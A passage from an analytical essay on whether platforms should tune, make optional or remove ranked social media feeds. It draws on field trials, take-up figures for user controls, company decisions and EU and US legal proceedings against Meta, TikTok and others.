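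The changes in attitude are small, but Stray and colleagues calculate that 1.5 degrees equals about two and a half years of the rise in American polarisation. They also note that a company can run a new ranking indefinitely, unlike a one-off discussion or lesson. Their trial may understate what a platform could achieve, because it reached people only on desktop computers and most social media use is on phones. However, their sample leaves out everyone who removed the extension within a week, who may include people who disliked the new feed.

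Evidence on satisfaction is more mixed. In the trial by Piccardi and colleagues, people with fewer flagged posts reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but the difference was gone in the survey after the trial. In the longer trial, people reported slightly worse experiences on average, mainly because of two of the five versions. One of these two, which added news, also reduced polarisation the most. The version that moved insults down reduced polarisation almost as much without significantly worsening people's experiences. Gauthier and colleagues found that switching in either direction had no significant effect on life satisfaction, so removal does not seem to make people happier or unhappier in general.

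If the objection to a feed is that it spreads hostility, current evidence favours tuning. Re-ranking directly reduced hostile content with little or no loss of use, while returning to chronological order considerably reduced use of Meta's platforms and increased another harm. But these results do not address the objection that a company is choosing which politics people see. Using a model to identify political posts too hostile to rank highly involves more judgement about speech than counting clicks does, and three-quarters of the participants in the shorter trial said they noticed no effect on their experience of X.

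### Do people use the controls they get?

Making a default optional helps only those who use the option. When a trial on X began in 2023, 24% of participants had already chosen the time-ordered feed. That is a high share for an opt-in setting, though the sample included only fairly active users. Those who had chosen it were slightly older, more likely to have been to college and more likely to use X for serious news. Their choice is good evidence that the option was worth offering, but weak evidence of whether everyone else would like the feed.

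EU law requires very large platforms to let people turn off personalised recommendations, so Europe should be the best place to study such choices. The European Commission names TikTok, Facebook and Instagram among the services that now offer this option. But companies and their auditors have concentrated on whether the option exists. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) reports that Meta's auditors inspected Facebook, found that people could select and change their preferred option, and reached nearly identical conclusions about Instagram. The audits do not cover how users experience the controls.

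Even a published count may be hard to interpret. TikTok told the EU that 2,619,937 users there had filtered out particular hashtags or keywords as of March 2025. Chapman and Steinberg (2026) point out in *Measuring Risk* that this count doesn't show whether the filter works. The share of users is 2.6% if 100 million people could have used the filter, and 1.3% if 200 million could have. Neither share would show how many people wanted to avoid a topic, or how often it still appeared after they had filtered it.

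Opinion polls suggest much wider interest than these numbers do. Before the 2024 European elections, YouGov asked 4,182 adults in France, Germany and Ireland whether social media companies should stop "using behavioural profiling by default" and show people what they choose to see. People v. Big Tech, the campaign group that commissioned the survey, reports that 61% were in favour and 9% against. The question described ranking unattractively and the alternative attractively, and it mentioned none of the losses that the Facebook experiment found. The poll shows support for the principle of user control more clearly than demand for a particular feed.

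Custom feeds show how easily an owner can overestimate how much people use a control. *Paper Skygest* (2026) studies a feed of academic papers on Bluesky. In part of the data, users gave 161,669 likes to posts that the feed had shown them, but only 8,637 of these came within a minute of opening the feed. Some of the rest may have come from slow readers, and others from people who saw the same post elsewhere. Users were also much more likely to like or repost posts near the top, so people who choose a feed are still influenced by its order.

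People may press a "not interested" button often without getting what they want. To test whether the button works, a company could spend a week acting on presses from a random half of the people who use it and ignoring presses from the rest, then count how many similar posts each group sees. If people with a working button see 18 posts about diets and people whose presses had no effect see 20, the button removes only a tenth of what they were trying to avoid. Counting presses would not reveal this, and might make a useless button look popular, since people have to keep pressing it.

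The most detailed figures on take-up come from US lawsuits and concern tools for limiting screen time. They show what happens when a company turns one tool on for everybody and leaves people to find similar ones themselves, although none of these tools select content. Chapman and Steinberg collected the figures from court documents, mostly ones the plaintiffs chose to cite, and the companies say they have not yet had a full opportunity to present their side.

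TikTok turned on daily time-limit reminders by default in 2023, and 77% to 91% of users had them between January 2024 and January 2025. Over the same period, about 1.5% used optional screen-time breaks and 0.7% to 1.8% used optional sleep reminders. Meta correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not turn on a similar break feature. Chapman and Steinberg found in *Measuring Risk II* (2026) that less than 0.33% of teenage Snap users were enrolled in the company's tool for parents. An internal message described the tool's original aim as having "a feature we can point regulators, interested parents, and press to".

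High take-up does not prove that a tool works, because people can leave a reminder switched on and dismiss it every time it appears. In TikTok's own tests, its screen-time tools reduced minors' use by about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 at weekends. At the time, the heaviest tenth of users aged 13 to 17 were spending more than four hours a day on the app.

### Why an option goes unused

If 2% of people use a time-ordered feed, a company can't conclude that the other 98% are content with the ranking. Some may not know that the alternative exists, and others may have tried to find it and given up. The organ donation experiment suggests that inertia may also keep people on the default, because many participants went along with whichever option was preselected even though both were in front of them.

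TikTok's figures show how several of these causes can operate together. Only 37% of users knew that the screen-time tools existed, so ignorance must explain part of the low take-up. It can't explain all of it, because even if everyone who used the optional breaks knew about the tools, only about 4% of those who knew used the breaks. Contentment isn't a sufficient explanation either, since between 20% and 59% of users, depending on the document, told TikTok that they wanted more such tools. An expert for the plaintiffs counted seven steps to change the settings, which points to obstruction. The figures come from different documents and perhaps different groups of users, so they can't be used to work out how much each cause contributed.

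A company could measure the causes by dividing users at random and making the option easier to find and use for some groups than for others. The results might look like this:

| What each random group gets | Share using the time-ordered feed a month later |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 2% |
| A message explaining that the feed exists and where to find it | 5% |
| The same message with a one-tap switch | 15% |
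| A screen on which everyone has to pick a feed, with neither preselected | 40% |

In this example, telling people about the feed adds three percentage points, the part due to ignorance. Making the switch easy adds ten more, the part due to obstruction. Requiring a choice adds another 25, mostly from people who knew about the feed and could have switched in a second but had not bothered. The remaining 60% picked the ranking even when they had to choose, so they can fairly be described as content with it, at least until they have tried the alternative.

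The 25 points are the hardest to interpret. Some of these people may have wanted a time-ordered feed for years, while others may have tapped an option at random to get past the screen. The company can learn more by leaving the one-tap switch in place and seeing who goes back. If most of them return to the ranked feed within a week, they had little desire to leave it. If they stay, that is better evidence that they wanted the new feed, but not proof, because people tend to keep whatever setting they already have. The company could also survey them briefly on whether they remember choosing it.

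A company can find evidence of obstruction without an experiment by counting how many people open the settings, reach the relevant page and leave without changing anything, or search the help pages for a way to turn the ranking off. But it may not want to look. According to documents that Chapman and Steinberg cite, TikTok's leadership approved screen-time tools on the condition that they did not reduce use by more than 5%. A company with such a rule has a reason to keep a control hard to find, and outsiders who see only that few people use the control can't tell whether the rest are satisfied with the default or were unable to find the control.

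The reason people keep a default matters for the choice between offering an opt-out and removing the default. If people do not know about the opt-out or the company has made it hard to use, the company can correct those faults while keeping the default. If inertia is the main cause, better messages and fewer steps will not help much, and the company's choice of default will decide what many people see. The company then has to justify that default directly and cannot answer critics by pointing to the opt-out.

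### What a staged withdrawal can measure

An owner considering removal can turn off the default for a small random group, study the results, and then extend or reverse the change. Twitter ran a simple version of this trial in March 2021 when it tested uncropped previews. Owners can learn several things from such a trial that they can't learn from interviews.

Comparing users who lose the ranking with users who keep it can reveal effects that people do not notice or would not report. The comparison also includes people who leave, whom a later survey of users would miss. If 3% of those who lose the ranking close their accounts, and only 1% of those who keep it do, the withdrawal probably caused about 2% of those who lost it to leave. The company can then ask some of the people who left why they did.

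A trial that runs long enough can also separate the disruption of a change from its lasting effects. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that people take about three months to adjust to a new ranking. If use is down 10% in the first week but only 2% in the fourth month, most of the early loss came from unfamiliarity. The X experiment lasted seven weeks, which may have been too short to show the difference.

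Gauthier and colleagues' results suggest including new users in a trial as a separate group. Long-standing users still follow accounts that the ranking recommended, so a trial limited to them measures the effect of withdrawing a default from people it has already influenced. Giving a random half of new users a time-ordered feed from their first day would show how the default affects people with no previous exposure to it. A platform owner needs both results, because existing users bear the disruption of the change and new users will eventually make up most of the platform.

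Small effects can only be detected reliably in large groups. The longer re-ranking trial found a reduction in polarisation of 0.027 standard deviations. A simple comparison of two groups would need about 21,500 survey respondents in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Only 3,739 people completed the trial's last survey, and the researchers used earlier answers from the same people to make their estimates more precise. A large platform could recruit enough people within days, so a company that tests a withdrawal on a few thousand users and announces that it found no harm has chosen a test that could easily miss a small one.

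### What changes only when everyone switches

Even a very large trial barely changes writers' incentives, and other readers still have ranked feeds. Someone with a time-ordered feed still sees what her friends share, which they may have found through the ranking. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) makes this criticism of the 2020 Facebook and Instagram experiment, whose participants still saw posts that the algorithm had recommended to other people. The experiment therefore tested a time-ordered view of a ranked network, and its finding that attitudes did not change may not hold for a network without ranking. Stray and colleagues say their own trial cannot estimate the effects of changing the feed for all users. They expect those effects to be favourable, because less polarised people share less polarising content and prominent writers would have less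 reason to provoke.

The same limit applies to features much simpler than a feed. Suppose a photo service shows uncropped pictures to 5% of viewers. Those viewers can say whether they like the larger previews. Artists are among the people the change is meant to help, but an artist would hardly notice an improvement because her pictures would still be cropped for the other 95% of her audience. The service could instead choose 5% of the people who post and show their pictures uncropped to everyone. That trial would measure the benefit to artists, but viewers would see so few uncropped pictures that they would barely notice the loss of screen space.

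Simulations can provide evidence that trials cannot, but their results depend on their assumptions. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models a time-ordered feed across a whole network. In the model, engagement falls on average, as it did in the field experiments, but rises in about a third of the months. If real platforms behave like this, a company that withdrew its ranking for only one month could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the effect on its business.

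An owner can look for such network effects by withdrawing the ranking from more users in steps and checking whether the effect on each person changes. Suppose people without the ranking see 5% fewer hostile posts when they make up 1% of users, 8% fewer when they make up 10%, and 20% fewer when they make up 50%. The growing effect would suggest that other people are sharing different posts or that writers are adapting. If the effect stayed at 5%, the 1% trial would probably be a fair guide to a wider withdrawal. Predicting the effect of withdrawing the ranking from everyone would still involve some guesswork, since writers who can reach half their readers by provoking them may not change until the ranking has gone for all users.

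## Who can remove a default: companies, regulators and courts

Twitter's researchers could recommend ending automatic cropping, but the decision was the company's. Outsiders who want a default changed have to persuade its owner or find someone who can compel the owner, usually a regulator or a court. Value sensitive design was developed mainly for cases where the owner can be persuaded.

### What the method assumes about companies

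Friedman and colleagues hope that value sensitive design will also serve a company's own aims by bringing in revenue, loyal customers and contented staff. They accept that values may conflict with "economic objectives, power, and other factors", and for such cases they propose that designers develop alternatives. In their example, a standards committee is about to adopt a protocol that threatens privacy. If designers can show another protocol that does the same job, citizens, politicians and the committee's own staff can answer the claim that there was only one reasonable choice.

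The chapter treats a company's motives and reward structures as a subject for empirical study, and it refers readers to participatory design for dealing with unequal power. It offers no way to make an unwilling owner adopt the better design. Proposing an alternative helps when the owner thinks a change is impossible, but does little when the owner objects that it would cost too much.

The cost to a company depends heavily on which option critics ask for. Suppose an app earns €60 a year from each of 10 million users, and its revenue falls in line with use. If a time-ordered feed cuts use by 5%, making that feed the default for everyone costs €30 million a year. If the company instead adds a switch and 2% of people use it, the cost is €600,000 a year. The company can afford to agree to a switch, particularly one that few people find, while fighting any change to the default. Some of the re-ranking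 trials reduced hostile content with no measurable loss of use, so this conflict is avoidable and the founders' hope is realistic where that result holds.

### What companies have withdrawn on their own

Facebook launched Trending Topics, a list of popular news subjects shown beside the feed, in 2014. In May 2016 the technology site Gizmodo reported claims by former contractors that curators had kept conservative news off the list. Facebook denied any systematic bias, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, met a group of prominent conservatives. That August the company dismissed the curators and relied more on software. Within days the list promoted a false story that Fox News had fired the presenter Megyn Kelly.

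Facebook announced on 1 June 2018 that it would remove the Trending list the following week. It said its research showed that people found the list less and less useful. The list ran in only five countries and accounted for less than 1.5% of clicks to news publishers on average. By the company's account, research prompted the removal, but that research concerned usefulness rather than values. Facebook published no study of what readers, publishers or the people in the news thought such a list should do.

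In late 2024, Apple's phones began to condense groups of notifications into short AI-written summaries. That December, the BBC complained about a summary that carried its name and falsely stated that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. Apple first promised a clearer label. After further errors, it suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps, but not for other apps, first in a test version of its software on 16 January 2025 and then for everyone later that month.

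Apple brought the news summaries back in September 2025 as an opt-in, with a warning that a summary might change a headline's meaning. Within a year, it had moved from an automated default to removal in one context and then to an opt-in. It published no stakeholder research. The BBC was an indirect stakeholder with a very large audience, while Mangione, whom the error concerned most directly, had no comparable way to put pressure on Apple.

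Mozilla chose to let Firefox users opt out of AI features. On 2 February 2026 it announced that version 148, due later that month, would have a single switch to block current and future AI features. Users could also control features individually, including previews that summarise a linked page, and their settings would survive updates. Many users had objected in December 2025 when Mozilla's new chief executive described plans for an AI browser. Mozilla said it had heard both from people who wanted nothing to do with AI and from people who wanted useful AI tools. Gathering this feedback was a kind of elicitation, though it came from people who had chosen to speak up.

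Switches in feeds have been more limited. In October 2025, Pinterest began letting people see fewer AI-generated pictures in certain categories, which changes which pictures are available to rank but leaves the ranking on.

None of these companies appears to have given up much revenue. Apple earns most of its money from devices and Mozilla from search engine payments, and few people clicked on Trending. Twitter is the most instructive comparison because it had evidence against two features. In October 2021, five months after it ended most cropping, it published research showing that its ranked feed amplified right-leaning politicians more than left-leaning ones in six of the seven countries studied, but it kept the ranking. This doesn't prove that Twitter kept it for the money, since the cause of the disparity was unclear and many users presumably valued the ranking. Still, the removal of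 cropping is weak evidence that a company would also remove a ranked feed.

Members of the ethics team that studied cropping had also worked on the feed research. On 4 November 2022, about a week after Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company dismissed nearly the whole team in a mass layoff. Its published papers and code remained available, so outsiders could still use them as evidence, but the team could no longer make its case inside the company.

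### European law: an alternative that people can keep

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives outsiders some of the leverage that value sensitive design lacks. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) describes the three most relevant articles. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations and, where they offer several versions of a feed, to let people switch between them directly and easily. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version that does not rely on profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. Article 25 prohibits manipulative interfaces.

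These articles let the company choose the default. They also do not require a time-ordered feed, because showing everyone the same list of the most popular posts involves no profiling either.

The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta over how it had carried out these duties. Facebook and Instagram had a non-profiled feed, but people had trouble finding it, and the apps returned to the profiled one when users opened a new session or moved to another section. On 2 October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to preserve a user's choice and make the option easy to reach. It reasoned that a user who moves between sections has not decided to undo her earlier choice, and that making her choose repeatedly leads to "choice fatigue".

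Meta argued that the changes would take six to twelve months and that any order should lapse after the Dutch election at the end of October 2025. By its own estimate, the order would have lapsed before Meta could comply. Most Dutch users got the changes on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling.

On 10 March 2026, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld both orders in *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom*. By then Meta had dropped its challenge to the finding that it had broken the DSA, though it said it would contest the point in separate proceedings. The judges left the penalty at €100,000 a day but raised the ceiling from €5 million to €10 million, which Meta would reach after 100 days of non-compliance. The full penalty is less than Meta takes in per hour, based on its 2024 revenue of about $165 billion.

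Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) shows how much work it took to check whether Meta had complied. Meta introduced the changes in stages and often showed different groups different versions of the same screen, so the testers could not easily distinguish a bug or an experiment from a breach. By August, Bits of Freedom thought Meta was following all the orders. Meta has appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will review how the lower courts applied the law but will not reassess the facts. Until it rules, Dutch users have a lasting choice that the orders do not give users elsewhere in the EU.

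The case supports the founders' idea about alternative designs. The District Court gave the comments section of Meta's own apps as an example of an accessible control. People could already choose "For you" or "Latest" there, so Meta could hardly argue that such a control was impossible. But the orders did not settle whether the alternative has to be as good as the default. Bits of Freedom complained that the non-profiled version lacked important functions, but the appeal judges set the complaint aside because Bits of Freedom had not attached a claim to it.

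### European proceedings that would change the default

The European Commission has gone further under Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA, which require the largest platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to users' health. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay and personalised recommendations broke the DSA. TikTok called the findings "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, which followed on 6 November, concerns "rabbit holes", in which a person who watches videos about sadness or body image gets more and more of them.

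The proposals for Meta are the most specific. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), published on 10 July, says Meta should turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add effective screen-time breaks and make its recommendations less focused on engagement. The first measure would change a default, while the last is tuning. The Commission had concluded that Meta's optional tools were not enough, because the time-management tools were too easy to dismiss and the parental controls required too much time and skill.

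None of these findings is final. Meta and TikTok can reply, and a final decision against either could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. For the imaginary app above, with €600 million in revenue, the maximum fine would be €36 million, slightly more than a year's cost of changing the default.

The main legal objection is that companies could not have known what the law required. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) notes that the DSA never mentions autoplay or infinite scroll, and that the Commission has issued no guidelines on addictive design, although Article 35 allows it to. The Commission's first DSA fine, against X, came about 17 months after the preliminary findings, so comparable decisions on TikTok and Meta might come in the second half of 2027, with appeals to follow. On this reading, the findings serve mostly to bargain for voluntary changes.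 One can reply that Article 35 does name interface design and recommender systems among the things a company may have to adapt, and that a list of forbidden features would soon be out of date. But this does not explain why the Commission issued no guidelines, which would have given users and researchers a say before the bargaining began.

Liability may change companies' incentives more than fines do. *The Algorithm, Singular* (Hof, 2026) describes a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that a service which uses an algorithm to control how content spreads can lose its hosting protection, which shields it from liability for what users post. *Meta faces up to 250,000 euro fine per fake Finanzfluss ad* (Rijo, 2026) reports that judges in Frankfurt then applied this ruling to Meta's feed ranking and advertising auction in a case about fake adverts. *The Algorithm, Apparently Chronological* (Hof,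 2026) reports that a German court has also named Mastodon and Bluesky as networks that could keep the protection. Hof thinks the court misunderstood Bluesky's feeds but welcomes its reasoning about user control. If higher courts agree, a company that ranks posts for everyone will face a legal risk that it could reduce by letting users choose the order.

### American law: a changed default for minors

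California's SB 976, passed in 2024, changes the default, but only for minors. Platforms may not give them a feed built from their past behaviour unless a parent consents, which makes the feed an opt-in that the parent controls. Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, adds that the law limits a minor's default feed to an hour a day and requires platforms to assess users' ages by 2027.

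The industry group NetChoice challenged the law first. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let the feed rules stand but blocked a provision on hiding "like" counts, as EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice’s Attack on California’s Addictive Feed Regulation* explains. Meta, TikTok and YouTube then sued separately. Judge Edward Davila refused on 5 August 2026 to block the contested provisions, and later that month he refused to suspend them during the companies' appeal. He found the companies had not shown that complying in the meantime would cause them irreparable harm, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). The appeal is before the Ninth Circuit.

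New York passed a similar law in 2024, which takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general adopts final rules. Virginia instead set a default limit of one hour a day on each platform for under-16s. Kalau (2026) reports in *A federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement of Virginia's one-hour default limit* that the law took effect on 1 January 2026 and that a judge blocked it on 27 February because NetChoice was likely to win its free-speech challenge.

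Juries can also put pressure on companies. Verfassungsblog's *Towards a Legal Concept of Digital Well-Being* (2026) notes that a jury held Meta and YouTube liable for addictive features in March 2026. Such a verdict makes a feature more expensive to keep but does not prescribe a replacement.

| Rule | What it imposes | What someone who chooses nothing gets | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
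| DSA, Article 27 | Disclosure, and easy switching where several feeds exist | The company's ranking | In force |
| DSA, Article 38 | An available alternative | The company's ranking | In force |
| Dutch orders against Meta | A lasting choice | The company's ranking | In force, with an appeal at the Supreme Court |
| Commission's proposals for Meta | A changed default for autoplay and scrolling, and a tuned ranking | Videos that wait for a tap, and a less engagement-driven feed | Preliminary |
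| California's SB 976 | A changed default for minors | A feed not built from past behaviour | Courts have let the feed rules stand so far, with an appeal pending |
| Virginia's time limit | A changed default for under-16s | The usual ranking, for an hour a day | Blocked in February |

### Free expression, age checks and lost ranking

The companies say arranging a feed is speech. They rely on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case in which the US Supreme Court treated a platform's decisions about what to allow as protected expression. Davila accepted that moderation can express a view, but wrote that a personalised feed is "merely a mirror" of users' perceived interests. A platform shows someone cat videos because it predicts he will watch them, not to express a view of its own.

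This distinction is less clear than it looks, because a company that ranks by engagement has still decided what its feed is for. The weights X published include many such decisions. The best reply is that a business goal is not a message to anyone. Even so, under Davila's reasoning, a company that moves insults down because it thinks them harmful has a better claim to be expressing a view than one that ranks purely for clicks. This is awkward for tuning, because the more a feed reflects deliberate values, the harder it may be for a state to regulate.

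Teenagers have free-speech rights of their own. *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights* (Mackey, 2026) summarises a brief in which the Electronic Frontier Foundation and two other groups argue that SB 976 keeps young people from speech they want to receive. California can answer that a teenager may still search for a subject or follow an account. That answer is fair for someone who knows what to look for, but weaker for a boy who is questioning his religion, would not think to search for others like him, and cannot ask his parents to turn the recommendations on.

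Age checks affect everyone, because a platform cannot identify minors without also checking adults. Critics including Masnick and Gellis, who write for the blog Techdirt, warn that these checks are spreading to social media from pornography sites, for which the Supreme Court approved them in 2025. Lawmakers could avoid age checks by having ranking turned off by default for all users and letting anyone turn it back on. Platforms would not need to know users' ages, and teenagers would not need a parent's permission. However, adults who like their feeds would have to turn ranking back on, and a state would probably find it harder to justify the rule in court without the special case for protecting children.

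Meta also says SB 976 would make Facebook and Instagram "unrecognizable" to the minors concerned, according to MediaPost's *Social Platforms Make New Push To Block Law Restricting Recommendations* (2026). The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but minors would lose something. When researchers removed the ranking for adult Facebook users in 2020, those users saw more content from untrustworthy sources. The law still allows a ranking that treats everyone alike, such as one that favours reliable sources. Such a ranking could prevent some of that harm, but it could not find the few posts that match one girl's particular interest, such as beekeeping.

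### What a value sensitive design study could tell a court

Several of these disputes depended on facts that nobody seems to have tested with users. Bits of Freedom told the appeal court that Instagram users would not realise that a small "v" beside "For You" opens a menu with the other feed. The judges found it "sufficiently plausible" that people would recognise a common symbol. An empirical investigation could have asked 500 users to find the non-profiled feed within a minute. Meta's case would look strong if 450 succeeded and weak if only 150 did. If 350 succeeded, the judges would still have to decide how many people may fail before a control stops being "directly and easily accessible", which is a question about the law's purpose.

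The Commission could use this kind of evidence too. It says its findings on Meta draw on the company's documents and data, a review of the research and interviews with experts. It does not mention interviews with teenagers or other users. Researchers could ask them about autoplay, endless scrolling and personalised suggestions separately, and have them try each change for a few weeks. If most people welcomed videos that play only when tapped but missed the suggestions, the Commission could press for the first change and be more flexible about the second. Similarly, a study that included young people whose parents would refuse consent could give an American court evidence of what they lose under SB 976.

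A study of this kind could not settle whether a state may put a teenager's sleep ahead of her freedom to see what she likes, or whether that decision belongs to her, her parents, the company or a legislature. It also could not replace an order that the owner has to obey. Technical work may be the most useful contribution in court, because the excuse judges are least able to assess for themselves is that a change would take too long to build. If a company says it needs a year, the other side can show the judges a working prototype.
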